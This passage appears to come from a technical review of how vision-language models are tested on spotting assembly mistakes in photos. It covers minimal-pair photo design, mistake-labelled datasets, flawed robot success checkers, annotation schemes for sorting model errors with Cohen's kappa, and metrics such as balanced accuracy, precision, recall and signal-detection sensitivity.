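People tend to fix their mistakes. One participant attached a toy vehicle's cabin before its interior. The interior then wouldn't fit, so the participant had to take the cabin off again. A photo of the finished toy would show nothing wrong, so a useful test photo has to come from between the mistake and the correction.

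In video, the order of actions can reveal a mistake or a correction without any view of the object. For example, removing a part in the middle of assembling a toy suggests a correction. Sener and colleagues gave a model the correct names of the actions instead of the video, and it found 63% of the mistakes and 85% of the corrections. With features from the video, it found 47% of the mistakes and 30% of the corrections. The names still weren't enough for reliable checking, because only about half of the mistakes the model reported were real.

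### Edited and rendered images

Editing a correct photo leaves everything outside the edited area unchanged. But Zhao (2024) points out in *LogicAL* that existing methods for creating faulty product images damage the product's appearance at random. A real arrangement fault can consist of flawless parts combined wrongly, so detectors trained only on random damage may miss it.

A realistic edit is harder to make. Turning a shelf bracket upside down in a photo also means changing its shadow, the wall behind it and the place where it touches the shelf. If any of these looks wrong, a model can pass the test by detecting the edit instead of the mistake. One safeguard is to edit the correct photos as well, as Khangaonkar and colleagues did when they erased an object and pasted it back unchanged.

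Rendering a scene from 3D models gives consistent shadows and an exact record of where everything is, but the images may not look like photos. Schoonbeek and colleagues rendered 100,000 images of the toy car and used them to train a detector to find the car and identify its state of assembly. On real videos, the detector's mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.34 after training on rendered images alone, 0.55 after training on real images alone and 0.64 after training on both. The rendered images helped when added to real ones but were a poor substitute for them. A model's score on a rendered test may likewise be a poor guide to how well it judges photos.

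Simulated scenes can also be too simple, as in Bedi's experiment, where a colour filter could find the object.

### Building a minimal pair

A minimal pair removes many of these clues because its two images differ only in the detail being tested. The shelf bracket is a good subject if it can go on the wall either way up, with its wall arm below or above the shelf.

To photograph a shelf bracket in two positions, the photographer first drills both sets of screw holes, so that unused holes are visible in both photos. They fit and remove the bracket once in each position so both sets have similar marks. Then they put the camera on a tripod and fix the focus, exposure and lighting. They take photo A with the bracket's wall arm pointing down. For photo B, they move the same bracket and screws to the other position and keep the shelf at the same height.

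The model receives one photo and a drawing of the correct setup, with the question "Is the bracket fitted as the drawing shows?" If the drawing always showed the arm pointing down, a model could pass by favouring the more familiar arrangement. A second drawing with the arm pointing up reverses the answers:

| | Photo A: wall arm down | Photo B: wall arm up |
|---|---|---|
| **Drawing 1: wall arm down** | Correct | Mistake |
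| **Drawing 2: wall arm up** | Mistake | Correct |

A model that ignores the photo gives the same answer to both questions in the same row, and a model that ignores the drawing gives the same answer to both questions in the same column. Each gets two of the four questions right, as does a model that always says "yes". If the benchmark gives credit only for getting all four right, these strategies score zero, and random guessing succeeds (1/2)<sup>4</sup> = 1/16 of the time.

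People should check whether they can tell the two photos apart. If they can't, both photos need a "cannot tell" label. One set of four covers only one bracket on one wall, so a benchmark would need many brackets, rooms and camera angles.

### What the labels record

A label of "correct" or "wrong" is enough to calculate balanced accuracy, but many datasets record more. *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video* (Feldman, Shimshoni and Dror, 2026) describes EgoPER, a set of cooking videos that separates several kinds of deviation. The most detailed labels are in *IKEA Manuals at Work* (Liu, Eyzaguirre and colleagues, 2024), which adds them to furniture-assembly videos from the internet.

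| Dataset | Material | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| *Assembly101* | 362 sessions with toy vehicles | Each assembly action: correct, mistake or correction |
| *CaptainCook4D* | 384 cooking recordings | Each faulty step: a description and a category (preparation, measurement, technique, timing, temperature, missing step or order) |
| EgoPER | 389 cooking videos | Each action: correct, modification, slip, addition or correction |
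| *IndustReal* | 84 toy-car videos | Each of 11 components: correct, not yet correct or incorrect |
| *IKEA Manuals at Work* | 34,441 frames from 98 furniture videos | Each visible part: identity, outline, position and orientation |

*IndustReal* identifies the faulty part by giving each component of the car a 1 if it is correctly installed, a 0 if it isn't yet installed, and a −1 if it is installed incorrectly. The code 11100000000 describes a car with only its base, front chassis and front chassis pin in place. The 0 matters in photos of unfinished work because missing wheels are not a mistake if they are due to be installed later.

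The −1 code doesn't show what is wrong. A pin facing the wrong way and a nut used in place of a screw both get −1. When one participant used the wrong fastener on the front of the car, Schoonbeek and colleagues' detector falsely confirmed that the car was fully and correctly assembled.

*CaptainCook4D* classifies errors by what the cook got wrong, while EgoPER partly classifies them by their consequences. In EgoPER, stirring with a knife instead of a spoon is a modification, which may not affect the result. Pouring water into the wrong bowl is a slip, because it defeats the purpose of the step and someone has to correct it. *CaptainCook4D* would probably count the knife as a preparation error, a category that includes using a different tool.

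Reducing these labels to "correct" and "wrong" requires choosing which one applies to a harmless modification. The choice depends on whether the reference is the instruction or the intended result. For example, a builder who tightens a screw with a different screwdriver from the one the manual specifies has departed from the instruction, but the bookcase is still assembled correctly.

Action labels can be misleading when video frames become test photos. Suppose a builder fits a bookcase panel backwards at step 3 and then carries out step 6 correctly. A frame from step 6 is labelled "correct", although the bookcase still contains the mistake. The test maker must mark the fault in every later frame until the builder fixes it. *IndustReal*'s codes avoid this problem because they describe the whole car at each moment.

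In *IKEA Manuals at Work*, annotators watched each video in full before identifying the parts, because table legs look alike and some builders put a part in the wrong place and moved it later. The annotators then outlined each part with software that proposes an outline from a few clicks, and corrected the result with a brush. Automatic tools could not have replaced the annotators, because the better of the two tested produced outlines that overlapped theirs by only 16% on average.

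An outline doesn't determine a part's depth or angle, so the annotators also recorded its position and orientation in three dimensions. They matched points on a 3D model of the part to points in the frame, and software calculated a first estimate. Some estimates covered the right pixels but had the wrong depth or angle, so the annotators inspected the parts from other viewpoints and corrected the estimates.

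With these labels, a program can calculate whether a part is the wrong way round. If *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub> are the rotations of two parts relative to the camera, the rotation of part B relative to part A is

*R*<sub>AB</sub> = *R*<sub>A</sub><sup>T</sup> *R*<sub>B</sub>

where the superscript T reverses a rotation. Moving the camera changes *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub> but not *R*<sub>AB</sub>. The program can therefore compare *R*<sub>AB</sub> with its value in a 3D model of the finished furniture. For a bookcase panel fitted back to front, the two differ by 180 degrees. The program would also need a list of symmetrical parts, because a plain table leg turned by 180 degrees may still be correct.

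### Photos from industry

Many still images with known faults come from factory inspection. MVTec LOCO, published by the machine-vision company MVTec, contains 3,644 images in five categories, with every faulty region marked to the pixel. Some faults are structural, such as scratches and dents, and others are logical, such as a missing required object or a permitted object in the wrong place. The bracket with its arm pointing the wrong way would be a logical fault.

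Detectors that compare small patches of an image with patches from correct products have trouble detecting logical faults, because every patch can look normal. *Revisiting Deep Feature Reconstruction for Logical and Structural Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2024) explains that these detectors need to consider relations across the whole image.

Results for PatchCore, a patch-based detector, fit this explanation. *ADClaw* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that PatchCore gave a random faulty image a higher fault score than a random correct one 98% of the time on MVTec AD, an older collection, but 80% of the time on MVTec LOCO. *SALAD* (Fucka, 2025) reports 96% on MVTec LOCO for a newer detector that models how a product's parts are arranged. Such detectors learn from images of correct products. Factories have many of these images, but someone building a bookcase usually doesn't.

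In *MMAD*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) turned 8,366 images from MVTec LOCO and three other collections into 39,672 multiple-choice questions for vision-language models. Five of the seven question types are about faults: whether there is one, and its type, location, appearance and possible effect. The other two are about the product itself. By default, the model also receives an image of a correct product for comparison.

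GPT-4V wrote the questions and answers from an image with the fault marked in red, the name of the fault and a similar image without the fault. Then 26 people spent over 200 hours checking the results. If 200 hours is their combined total, they spent an average of about 18 seconds on each question in the final set. Three experts answered a small sample of the questions. Their answers matched the benchmark's 95% of the time on whether there was a fault, but only 75% of the time on the type of fault. Some of the questions about fault type may be hard or have debatable official answers.

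GPT-4o scored only 69% on judging whether there was a fault. Its average across the seven types of question was 75%, raised by a score of 95% on identifying the product. Newer models do better. *Global Logic and Local Search* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 correctly judged whether there was a fault 86% of the time on MMAD's MVTec images and 76% on those from another collection, VisA. Stronger models than these two exist as of late 2026.

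A model that can describe a fault may still fail to detect one. *InspectorGPT* (2026) introduces a model of the same name that averaged 82% on MMAD but scored 74% on whether there was a fault. Two other specialised models, OmniAD and JUDO, described faults better than the general model they were based on but were worse at detecting them. Questions about what a fault looks like imply that there is one, as does the prompt "Find the mistake".

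Scores for specialised and general models are also hard to compare. According to *Industrial Anomaly Detection via Defect-Grounded Reasoning in Visual Latent Space* (2026), several specialised models train on 20% of MMAD's questions and are tested on the rest.

The multiple-choice format also helps models. *RobustMAD* (2026) criticises it as unlike the open questions that inspectors ask. *AD-Copilot* (2026) reports that general models reached only 39% accuracy when they had to draw a box around the fault instead of choosing a description of its location, even though the box needed just a 10% overlap with the correct one to count as correct.

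MMAD provides fairly little evidence about arrangement, because only about a fifth of its questions use images from MVTec LOCO, the collection that Jiang and colleagues included to test logical faults.

### When the ground truth is wrong

A simulator records the exact position of every object, but a benchmark can still mislabel the result. Simulated robot benchmarks use a short program called a success checker to decide whether the robot completed its task. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited the checkers for 142 tasks in three benchmarks.

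For each task, a language model read the instruction and the checker's code and proposed up to four situations in which the two might conflict. It then wrote a program to create each situation in the simulator and ran the unmodified checker. A second model received the instruction, images of the scene and the checker's verdicts, but not the code, and judged whether the checker was wrong.

The checker gave the predicted verdict in 183 of 568 proposed situations. After the second model's review and the removal of duplicates, 61 defects remained across 49 tasks. The checker wrongly recorded a success in 40 of them and a failure in 21. Two people confirmed all 61, and a sample of 50 rejected cases contained no real defects. The audit could find defects only in situations the first model proposed, so the true number may be higher.

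In one task, a robot had to place an object on a stand. The checker tested the object's horizontal distance from the stand and whether the robot had sent the command to open its gripper, but not the object's height. As a result, it recorded a success while the robot still held a computer mouse 21 centimetres above the stand. Another checker was too strict and rejected an upside-down figure 8, which looks the same either way up.

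Song and colleagues repaired the checkers and rescored attempts by several robot policies, the programs that control the robots:

| Benchmark | Tasks rescored | Recorded successes that were wrong | Recorded failures that were wrong | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | All 50 | 3.3% to 10.2% | 0% to 3.9% | Down 2.7 to 3.9 points |
| RoboCasa365 | 13 with a known defect | 0% to 12.5% | 0% to 2.2% | Down 0 to 3.8 points |
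| RoboDojo | 11 with a known defect | 0% | 1.0% to 13.0% | Up 0.9 to 9.1 points |

*Ranges across the policies tested.*

The rates for RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo would probably be lower across all their tasks, because the researchers rescored only tasks where they had found a defect.

The repairs didn't change the policies' rankings on any of the three benchmarks, but on RoboDojo they cut the top policy's lead over the second from six successes to one, with 110 attempts per policy. Results on individual tasks changed far more. On a bell-pressing task, one policy's success rate fell from 95% to 20% because its gripper often stopped above the bell without touching it, while another policy kept all its successes.

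Errors like these also distort scores for models that judge the attempts. For π0.5, one of the policies tested on RoboTwin 2.0, 10.2% of the recorded successes and 1.6% of the recorded failures were wrong. If the repaired checkers are right, a vision-language model that judged every attempt correctly would have this balanced accuracy against the original records:

balanced accuracy = (0.898 + 0.984) / 2 ≈ 0.94

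The model would also appear to raise false alarms on a tenth of the labeled successes, but these would be real failures that the checker missed.

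## How are wrong answers sorted by cause?

If a model approves a shelf whose bracket is upside down, a benchmark with reliable ground truth can count the answer as a false confirmation, but the count doesn't identify the cause. The model may have misread the photo, misread the manual, or read both correctly and drawn the wrong conclusion. A closer photo might fix the first problem but wouldn't help with the other two.

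Researchers sort wrong answers by cause using an annotation scheme. Its labels describe the model's mistakes, unlike the labels on test images, which describe the builder's. The scheme needs a definition and an example for each error category, and a rule for answers that fit several categories. Researchers also need to check that annotators working separately choose the same labels.

### Three wrong answers about one shelf

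In the manual, the bracket's wall arm points down, but in the photo it points up. A simple scheme for wrong answers about this photo could have four categories:

- **Object error:** the model misses, invents or misidentifies an object, such as a screw that isn't there.
- **Arrangement error:** it misjudges where an object is, which way it faces or what it is attached to, such as describing a loose shelf as resting on its bracket.
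- **Reference error:** it misreads the manual, for example by taking the top of a drawing for the bottom.
- **Reasoning error:** it describes the photo and the manual correctly but draws the wrong conclusion.

If several categories fit, the annotator chooses the earliest error without which the answer would probably have been right. Here are three invented answers, all of them false confirmations:

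| Answer | Category |
|---|---|
| "Correct. The wall arm points down, as in the manual." | Arrangement error |
| "The manual shows the wall arm pointing down and yours points up, but the shelf is level, so it's fine." | Reasoning error |
| "Correct. The bracket is under the shelf, and the metal plate above it is a bookend." | Object error or arrangement error |

Two annotators could both follow the definitions and still disagree about the third answer. One might choose "object error" because the model misidentified part of the bracket as a bookend, while the other might choose "arrangement error" because the model detected the plate but not its connection to the bracket.

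An extra rule could settle this. For example, annotators could choose "arrangement error" whenever a model misidentifies a part because it misjudges what the part is attached to. They would then agree more often, but this wouldn't prove that the model made its mistake in that way.

### Finding the root cause

In *TuringSpace*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) wrote many rules of this kind. They tested models on 125 types of spatial puzzle, which a player solves by clicking and dragging on a web page. People solved 94.1% of the puzzles and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 74.1%. Some of the puzzles require the model to check an arrangement, although none are task photos. In one failure, a model falsely confirmed its own work after trying to straighten a crooked picture. It looked at the result, judged it level and submitted it three degrees off.

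The researchers read a sample of failures and listed ten possible causes. They then labelled 380 failed attempts by GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

| Group | Cause | What goes wrong | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Depth misjudgment | Misjudges size, distance, pose or which object hides another | 152 |
| Perception | Object misrecognition | Misses, miscounts or confuses visible objects | 36 |
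| Perception | Measurement error | Misestimates an angle, length or offset for reasons other than depth | 29 |
| Reasoning | Wrong criterion | Checks an easier property than the puzzle requires | 39 |
| Reasoning | Motion misprediction | Predicts wrongly how things will move | 34 |
| Reasoning | Rotation error | Imagines a turn, fold or cut wrongly | 33 |
| Reasoning | Viewpoint confusion | Uses the camera's view when the puzzle requires another | 17 |
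| Reasoning | Planning error | Makes moves in an order that leads to a dead end | 12 |
| Interaction | Missed observation | Skips the screen that shows the deciding clue | 28 |
| Interaction | Grounding error | Clicks somewhere other than the intended place | 0 |

Claude Opus 5.5 assigned one cause to each failure. It received the tested model's actions and screenshots, the model's reasoning where available, and an image of the correct solution. It could also run the puzzle's program to replay the attempt. It was instructed to find the earliest error without which the attempt would most likely have passed. If the tested model had misread a screenshot, the cause was perception. If it had read the scene correctly but drawn the wrong conclusion, the cause was reasoning. Any other error was classed as interaction.

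Perception errors caused 57.1% of the failures. They also caused 85 of the 129 failures (65.9%) on puzzles where the model could see the result of each action.

Under one rule for close cases, if a model misidentifies an object because it misjudges which objects touch, the cause is depth misjudgment, not object misrecognition. This rule would settle the bookend dispute. When a model gives no reasoning, another rule assigns the error to depth misjudgment if the wrong answer is exactly what someone would choose by treating the screen as flat. Some of the 152 cases may therefore have been classified from the answer alone.

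The order of the checks can also change the totals. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a program labels an error as spatial whenever the question contains a spatial or counting word, before it checks whether the model identified the right object but described it wrongly. Its count of spatial errors may therefore include some that belong in other categories. In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), the annotator picks one root cause but up to three failure categories, so the bookend answer could keep both labels.

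### Agreement beyond chance

One of Ding and colleagues' team labelled all 380 failures again independently and chose the same cause as Claude 90.3% of the time. Some of those matches would have happened by luck, especially because one category was so common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of matching labels and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

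To get *p*<sub>e</sub>, multiply the shares of items that the two annotators put in each category, then add up the results. The researcher put 152 of the 380 failures, or 40%, under depth misjudgment. If Claude used each category about as often as the researcher did, the calculation is:

*p*<sub>e</sub> ≈ 0.400² + 0.103² + 0.095² + … + 0.032² ≈ 0.21

κ ≈ (0.903 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.88

This matches the kappa that Ding and colleagues report.

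Raw agreement can be high even when kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is much lower. In *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), three researchers sorted 127 apparent model errors into genuine errors, bad or ambiguous questions, and mismatches in answer format. The two who agreed least still matched on 86.6% of the questions, but their kappa was only 0.53. Each had called at least 79% of the cases genuine errors, so they would have matched about 72% of the time by chance.

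Kappa also depends on how chance agreement is defined, and *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* lists several definitions. If chance meant choosing among the three labels with equal probability, the same 86.6% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

A high kappa shows only that annotators are consistent. Two annotators who apply the same rule about flat-looking answers will both label an error as depth misjudgment, even when it had another cause.

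### A model that labels its own mistakes

In *AgentVQA*, Gupta, Konan and colleagues (2026) relied more heavily on a model as annotator. Their benchmark has 1,000 multiple-choice questions from five areas. To analyse the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which got 55.7% of the questions right, they had it explain its answers, read some of the wrong ones and wrote separate error categories for each area.

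| Area | Error categories | Most common |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics | Spatial confusion, object misrecognition, action-time disconnect, selection error, chain-of-thought failure | Spatial confusion, 65% |
| Spatial planning | Viewpoint gap, categorization confusion, detection hallucination, logic collapse, scope misinterpretation | Viewpoint gap, 62% |
| First-person video | Motion misperception, perception gaps, spatial confusion, incomplete analysis, task misinterpretation | Motion misperception, 39% |
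| Games | Visual miscomprehension, rule misunderstanding, tracking drift, reasoning breakdown, context hallucination | Visual miscomprehension, 71% |
| Web agents | Grounding error, logical breakdown, visual hallucination, missing inference, action mismatch, goal misunderstanding | Grounding error, 78% |

The robotics categories apply most closely to checking a task photo. Spatial confusion means misjudging an object's location, orientation or relation to other objects, so it would cover a misread bracket. Object misrecognition means picking out the wrong object. An action-time disconnect is a mistake about what an action will cause or the order in which steps happen. In a selection error, the model reaches the right answer in its reasoning but picks a different option. Chain-of-thought failure is faulty reasoning about numbers or fine distinctions.

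Gemini 3.1 Pro then sorted its own wrong answers. For each one, it received the images, the options, the correct answer, and its earlier choice and reasoning. It chose the single best category or, if none applied, proposed a new one. Without this last option, the model might have to put unusual errors in the wrong category.

Some categories overlap. In spatial planning, "detection hallucination" means missing an object or reporting one that isn't there, while "logic collapse" means missing an object and then inventing reasoning to make up for it. An annotator could reasonably choose either for a model that overlooked a screw and then explained why none was needed. The shares also can't be compared across areas, because "viewpoint gap" covers misjudged distances that might count as spatial confusion in robotics.

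The researchers checked 100 of Gemini's labels by hand and considered them accurate, but they give no agreement rate or kappa. If they spread these checks evenly, each area got about 20. Even if all 20 were right, up to about 14% of the labels in that area could be wrong, at 95% confidence. Spatial confusion would still dominate in robotics with that many wrong labels, but small differences between the rarer categories might not hold.

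### Does the stated reasoning explain the answer?

Gemini's labels also depend on its earlier explanations, which may not describe how it reached its answers. In the first shelf answer, "the wall arm points down" looks like a misreading of the photo, but the model may have approved the shelf because it looked ordinary, then described the arm in a way that fit that answer. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) notes that a model can answer directly from its internal representation of an image, bypassing the reasoning it writes. The same doubt applies to Navasardyan and colleagues' interpretation of Gemma's reasoning about failed robot attempts.

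In a second analysis, Ding and colleagues examined the full reasoning behind 293 failed attempts by three open-weight models. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the wrong belief that caused each failure, and a researcher agreed with its labels in 92% of 50 sampled attempts. In 68% of the failures, the belief appeared within the first two steps. In 74%, the model later reported seeing something that supported the belief but wasn't on the screen. An annotator could mistake this later report for the cause of the failure, which is a good reason to look for the earliest error.

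The cause of a wrong answer can be hard to identify even with the full reasoning. In one example, Qwen3.8-Max had to choose the three toys behind a red cylinder. It wrote that a purple ball might be resting on top of the cylinder, which would leave exactly three toys behind it. It then rejected this possibility because it "recalled" that such puzzles never stack toys, although no such rule appeared on the screen.

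This would probably count as depth misjudgment under the rules for the ten causes, because the model ended up with the wrong layout. But the model seems to have let an assumption about puzzles override the correct reading. Models based their answer on an invented rule like this in 66% of the 293 attempts. A high share of "perception" errors therefore doesn't prove that the models failed to pick up the information from the image.

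Researchers can test whether a model's verdict depends on its written reasoning by changing that reasoning. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) describes this method, which earlier researchers developed for text-only models. For the shelf, a researcher would replace "points down" with "points up" in the model's reasoning and ask for the verdict again. If the model still approved the shelf, its verdict probably didn't depend on that sentence. A changed verdict would be harder to interpret, because the model might follow whatever text it is given.

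### Testing annotators with inserted errors

A model used as annotator might miss the same details as the model it is diagnosing. One way to test this is to put known errors into correct answers and see whether the annotator finds them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VIABLE*, did this with answers written for blind and low-vision people about videos of walking routes, indoor scenes and hands manipulating objects. They defined 12 types of failure:

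| Group | Failure | What is wrong with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Entity or attribute error | Wrong about an object's existence, category, quantity or physical state |
| Perception | Spatial mapping error | Wrong about a position, orientation or spatial relation |
| Perception | Text or detail miss | Misreads text or misses a small but important detail |
| Perception | Evidence omission | Leaves out important visible information or uncertainty |
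| Cognition | Temporal or step error | Omits steps or puts them in the wrong order |
| Cognition | Unjustified inference | Presents a guess as a fact |
| Cognition | Internal contradiction | Contains two conflicting statements |
| Action | Safety violation | Recommends a risky action or omits a warning |
| Action | Non-actionable guidance | Too vague to follow |
| Action | Clarification failure | Gives a firm answer when the scene is unclear |
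| Interaction | Redundant output | Padded with repetition or irrelevant material |
| Interaction | Truncated output | Ends before the essential information |

"Physical state" covers less in this classification than in a photo check. Calling an open drawer closed is an entity or attribute error, but misstating which way a bracket faces is a spatial mapping error. A test of furniture checks would need to count both kinds of error.

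Claude Sonnet 4.6 inserted one or two failures into each correct answer and left the rest of the answer unchanged. In one example, it changed "closes" to "opens again" so that the answer contradicted itself. Two of the researchers checked 200 altered answers. They found the intended failure in 94.8% and an unintended one in 6.8%, and their agreement with each other had a kappa of 0.849.

Seven models then acted as judges. They received the video frames, the question, the altered answer and definitions of the 12 failure types, and could name up to two failures. When an answer contained one inserted failure, a judge was right if either of its choices matched. Choosing two types at random would be right 17% of the time. GPT-5.4 was right 52.6% of the time, compared with 45.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and between 14.9% and 24.6% for the five open-weight models. When an answer contained two failures,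 GPT-5.4 named at least one 78.9% of the time, but both only 20.6% of the time.

Poor vision can't explain all of these misses, because the two strongest judges had particular trouble with internal contradictions, which a reader can find without the video. Some of the categories also overlap. Failing to mention a loose screw could be a missed detail or an evidence omission, so a judge might notice the problem but choose the other label. Zhao and colleagues didn't measure how often people would name the inserted error type, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty comes from the categories.

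The annotators in the two earlier studies also had an easier task because they had the correct answer, so GPT-5.4's 52.6% doesn't estimate how often Claude or Gemini found the right cause. But an annotator told that the bracket is upside down still has to check whether the photo also contains a "bookend", and it might accept a false description if it misses the same details as the model that wrote it.

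In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, on more than 4,000 altered answers and images and found similar weaknesses. In some settings, models left more than half of the inserted errors unpenalised, and fine spatial errors were especially hard. Sometimes a model named the error in its explanation but didn't lower the score, so an annotator's reasoning can contradict its verdict too. Models did better when they saw the original and altered versions side by side.

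Models may also be biased towards their own answers. When GPT-5.4 had to choose between its own answer and the reference, it chose its own 94.2% of the time regardless of the order in which they were shown. Some of its answers may have been better, but this result is still a reason to be careful when a model is the main annotator of its own mistakes, as Gemini was.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that natural failures may be subtler and more entangled than inserted errors. The type of an inserted error is known, but the error doesn't come from a model misreading a video. Claude created one, for example, by changing "closes" to "opens again". The test can therefore show whether an annotator recognises a contradiction, but not whether it can explain why a model produced one.

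### Human checks and controlled tests

Human labels are the most direct protection against blind spots that models share. Ding and colleagues used a researcher's labels as final for all 380 failures, so their totals don't depend on Claude's judgment alone. Checking only a sample takes less work. For *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), human experts, GPT-5.2 and Claude sorted the same 50 errors using the same definitions, and the kappas between the experts and the models were at least 0.57.

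Human labels can be wrong too. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) had to correct many human labels of which of two answers was better before using existing benchmarks.

Human annotators may be more willing than models to attribute wrong answers to flawed questions. In *On the Limits of Scale*, at least two of the three researchers called 15.7% of their questions bad or ambiguous, compared with 2.6% for GPT-5.4 and 10.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the researchers' sample of 127 questions deliberately included extra ones that a model had flagged. The models' rates seem to come from a larger set, since 2.6% of 127 isn't a whole number. Still, a scheme for task photos should include a category for unclear photos and wrong ground truth, or annotators will have to blame the model for both.

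Another approach is to ask the model further questions instead of interpreting its explanation. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as which country a pictured building is in. They first tested whether the model recognised the building. It had to say yes to the right name and no to three wrong ones, so a model that always said yes would fail. If the model recognised the building but had answered the original question wrongly, they repeated that question with the building's name included. A correct answer then meant that the model knew the fact but hadn't retrieved it from the picture. They warn that these results are practical diagnoses, not proof of a single true cause.

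The same method would work for the shelf. Researchers would show the model only the photo and ask whether the wall arm points up, then whether it points down. They would ask the same two questions about the drawing. Finally, they would state in words which way the arm points in the photo and in the drawing, and ask whether the bracket matches the manual.

If the model failed on the photo, the problem would be reading the arrangement. If it failed on the drawing, the problem would be the reference, and if it failed only when given both facts in words, the problem would be reasoning. A model might also pass all three tests after approving the shelf. It could then do each part of the check when asked, but didn't combine them when the question was "Did I do this right?"

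## What do the scores show, and what do they hide?

If one bookcase photo in ten contains a mistake, a model that always answers "correct" has an accuracy of 90%. A second model that accepts 95% of correct bookcases and rejects 60% of wrong ones has an accuracy of 91.5% on the same photos. That is only 1.5 points higher, even though the first model catches no mistakes at all. Balanced accuracy separates the two much better, at 0.5 for the first model and 0.775 for the second.

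Plain accuracy can also flatter a model when most attempts fail. The developers of RoboFAC-7B, the detector that answers "failure" to almost everything, reported an accuracy of 80.6%. Their test had 960 failures and 244 successes, so, as Navasardyan and colleagues point out, answering "failure" every time would have scored 79.7%. In their own balanced sample, RoboFAC-7B rejected every failure and accepted only 6.7% of successes. They applied those two rates to the original test:

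accuracy = (960 × 1.00 + 244 × 0.067) / 1,204 ≈ 0.811

This is within half a point of the published figure, so a detector with almost no ability to recognise success could have earned it.

### What a confirmation is worth

Balanced accuracy doesn't change with the base rate, which makes it useful for comparing models. But a builder who has just been told "correct" needs to know how likely the bookcase is to be wrong anyway, and that does depend on the base rate. Here is the second model on two sets of 1,000 photos:

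| | 10% have a mistake | 40% have a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Correct setups accepted | 855 | 570 |
| False confirmations | 40 | 160 |
| Mistakes caught | 60 | 240 |
| False alarms | 45 | 30 |
| Share of confirmations that are false | 40 of 895 (4.5%) | 160 of 730 (21.9%) |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.775 | 0.775 |

The model approves 40% of wrong bookcases in both sets, a figure that describes the model alone. The 4.5% and 21.9% also depend on the photos in each set. "False confirmation rate" could mean either kind of figure, so a benchmark's designers have to specify which one they report.

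Without a check, the builder's risk is the base rate. A confirmation from this model roughly halves that risk, from 10% to 4.5% or from 40% to 21.9%. That reduction may not be enough for someone who asked because a panel looked odd.

Real collections differ even more than these two sets. Before Navasardyan and colleagues balanced their data, failures made up about 7% of the labelled attempts in one source, RH20T, and 94% in another, PhAIL. If the bookcase model kept the same two rates, 3% of its confirmations would be wrong with RH20T's share of failures and 87% with PhAIL's.

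### Precision and recall

Many studies report precision and recall instead. With "mistake" as the positive class, a positive answer is a report of a mistake:

precision = mistakes caught / (mistakes caught + false alarms)

recall = mistakes caught / (mistakes caught + false confirmations)

Recall is 60% in both sets of photos. Precision is 60/105, or 57%, when 10% of the photos contain mistakes, and 240/270, or 89%, when 40% do. Precision is higher in the second set only because there are more mistakes to find and fewer correct bookcases that could raise false alarms. The F1 score combines precision and recall, so it also rises, from 0.59 to 0.72.

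The choice of positive class matters just as much. If a study treats "correct" as the positive class, the same model on the first set has a recall of 95% and a precision of 96% (855/895). These figures look excellent even though the model misses 40% of mistakes.

### Separating ability from bias

A model may miss mistakes because it can't tell incorrectly built bookcases from correct ones, or because it can but rarely reports a mistake. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It treats each photo as giving the model some amount of evidence for a mistake. The amounts for correct and incorrect setups form two overlapping bell curves, and the model reports a mistake when the evidence passes a threshold.

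The sensitivity, *d*′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in units of their spread. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models act, gives the standard formulas:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

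The hit rate here is the share of mistakes reported. The function *z* turns a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. For the bookcase model, the hit rate is 0.60 and the false-alarm rate is 0.05:

*d*′ = 0.253 − (−1.645) ≈ 1.90

*c* = −½ (0.253 − 1.645) ≈ 0.70

A positive *c* means a model is biased against reporting mistakes, but the sign depends on what counts as the signal. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), models judge whether two images show the same animal. "Same" is the signal there, so a negative *c* means a model is biased toward answering "yes".

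With the same *d*′ and a neutral threshold, the bookcase model would accept 83% of correct setups and approve 17% of wrong ones, instead of 40%. But if 10% of the setups were wrong, it would raise about 154 false alarms per 1,000 photos while catching 83 mistakes, so most of its warnings would be false.

A poorly placed threshold can cancel out a model's advantage in telling two categories apart. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models whether each of 198 faces was real or made by AI. Claude Fable 5 detected all 132 AI images but also called 23% of the real photos AI. Its sensitivity (*d*′) was 3.41, compared with about 2.4 for adults in their twenties, but its balanced accuracy was almost the same as theirs (88.6% and 88.5%) because it was strongly biased toward answering "AI" (*c*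 = −0.97). GPT-5.6 Sol had a *d*′ of 3.13 and a milder bias toward answering "real" (*c* = 0.44), and its balanced accuracy was 92.8%. The two models' *d*′ values are too close to rank, given the uncertainty. Portraits aren't task photos, so the direction of these biases is weak evidence of how the models would err on furniture.

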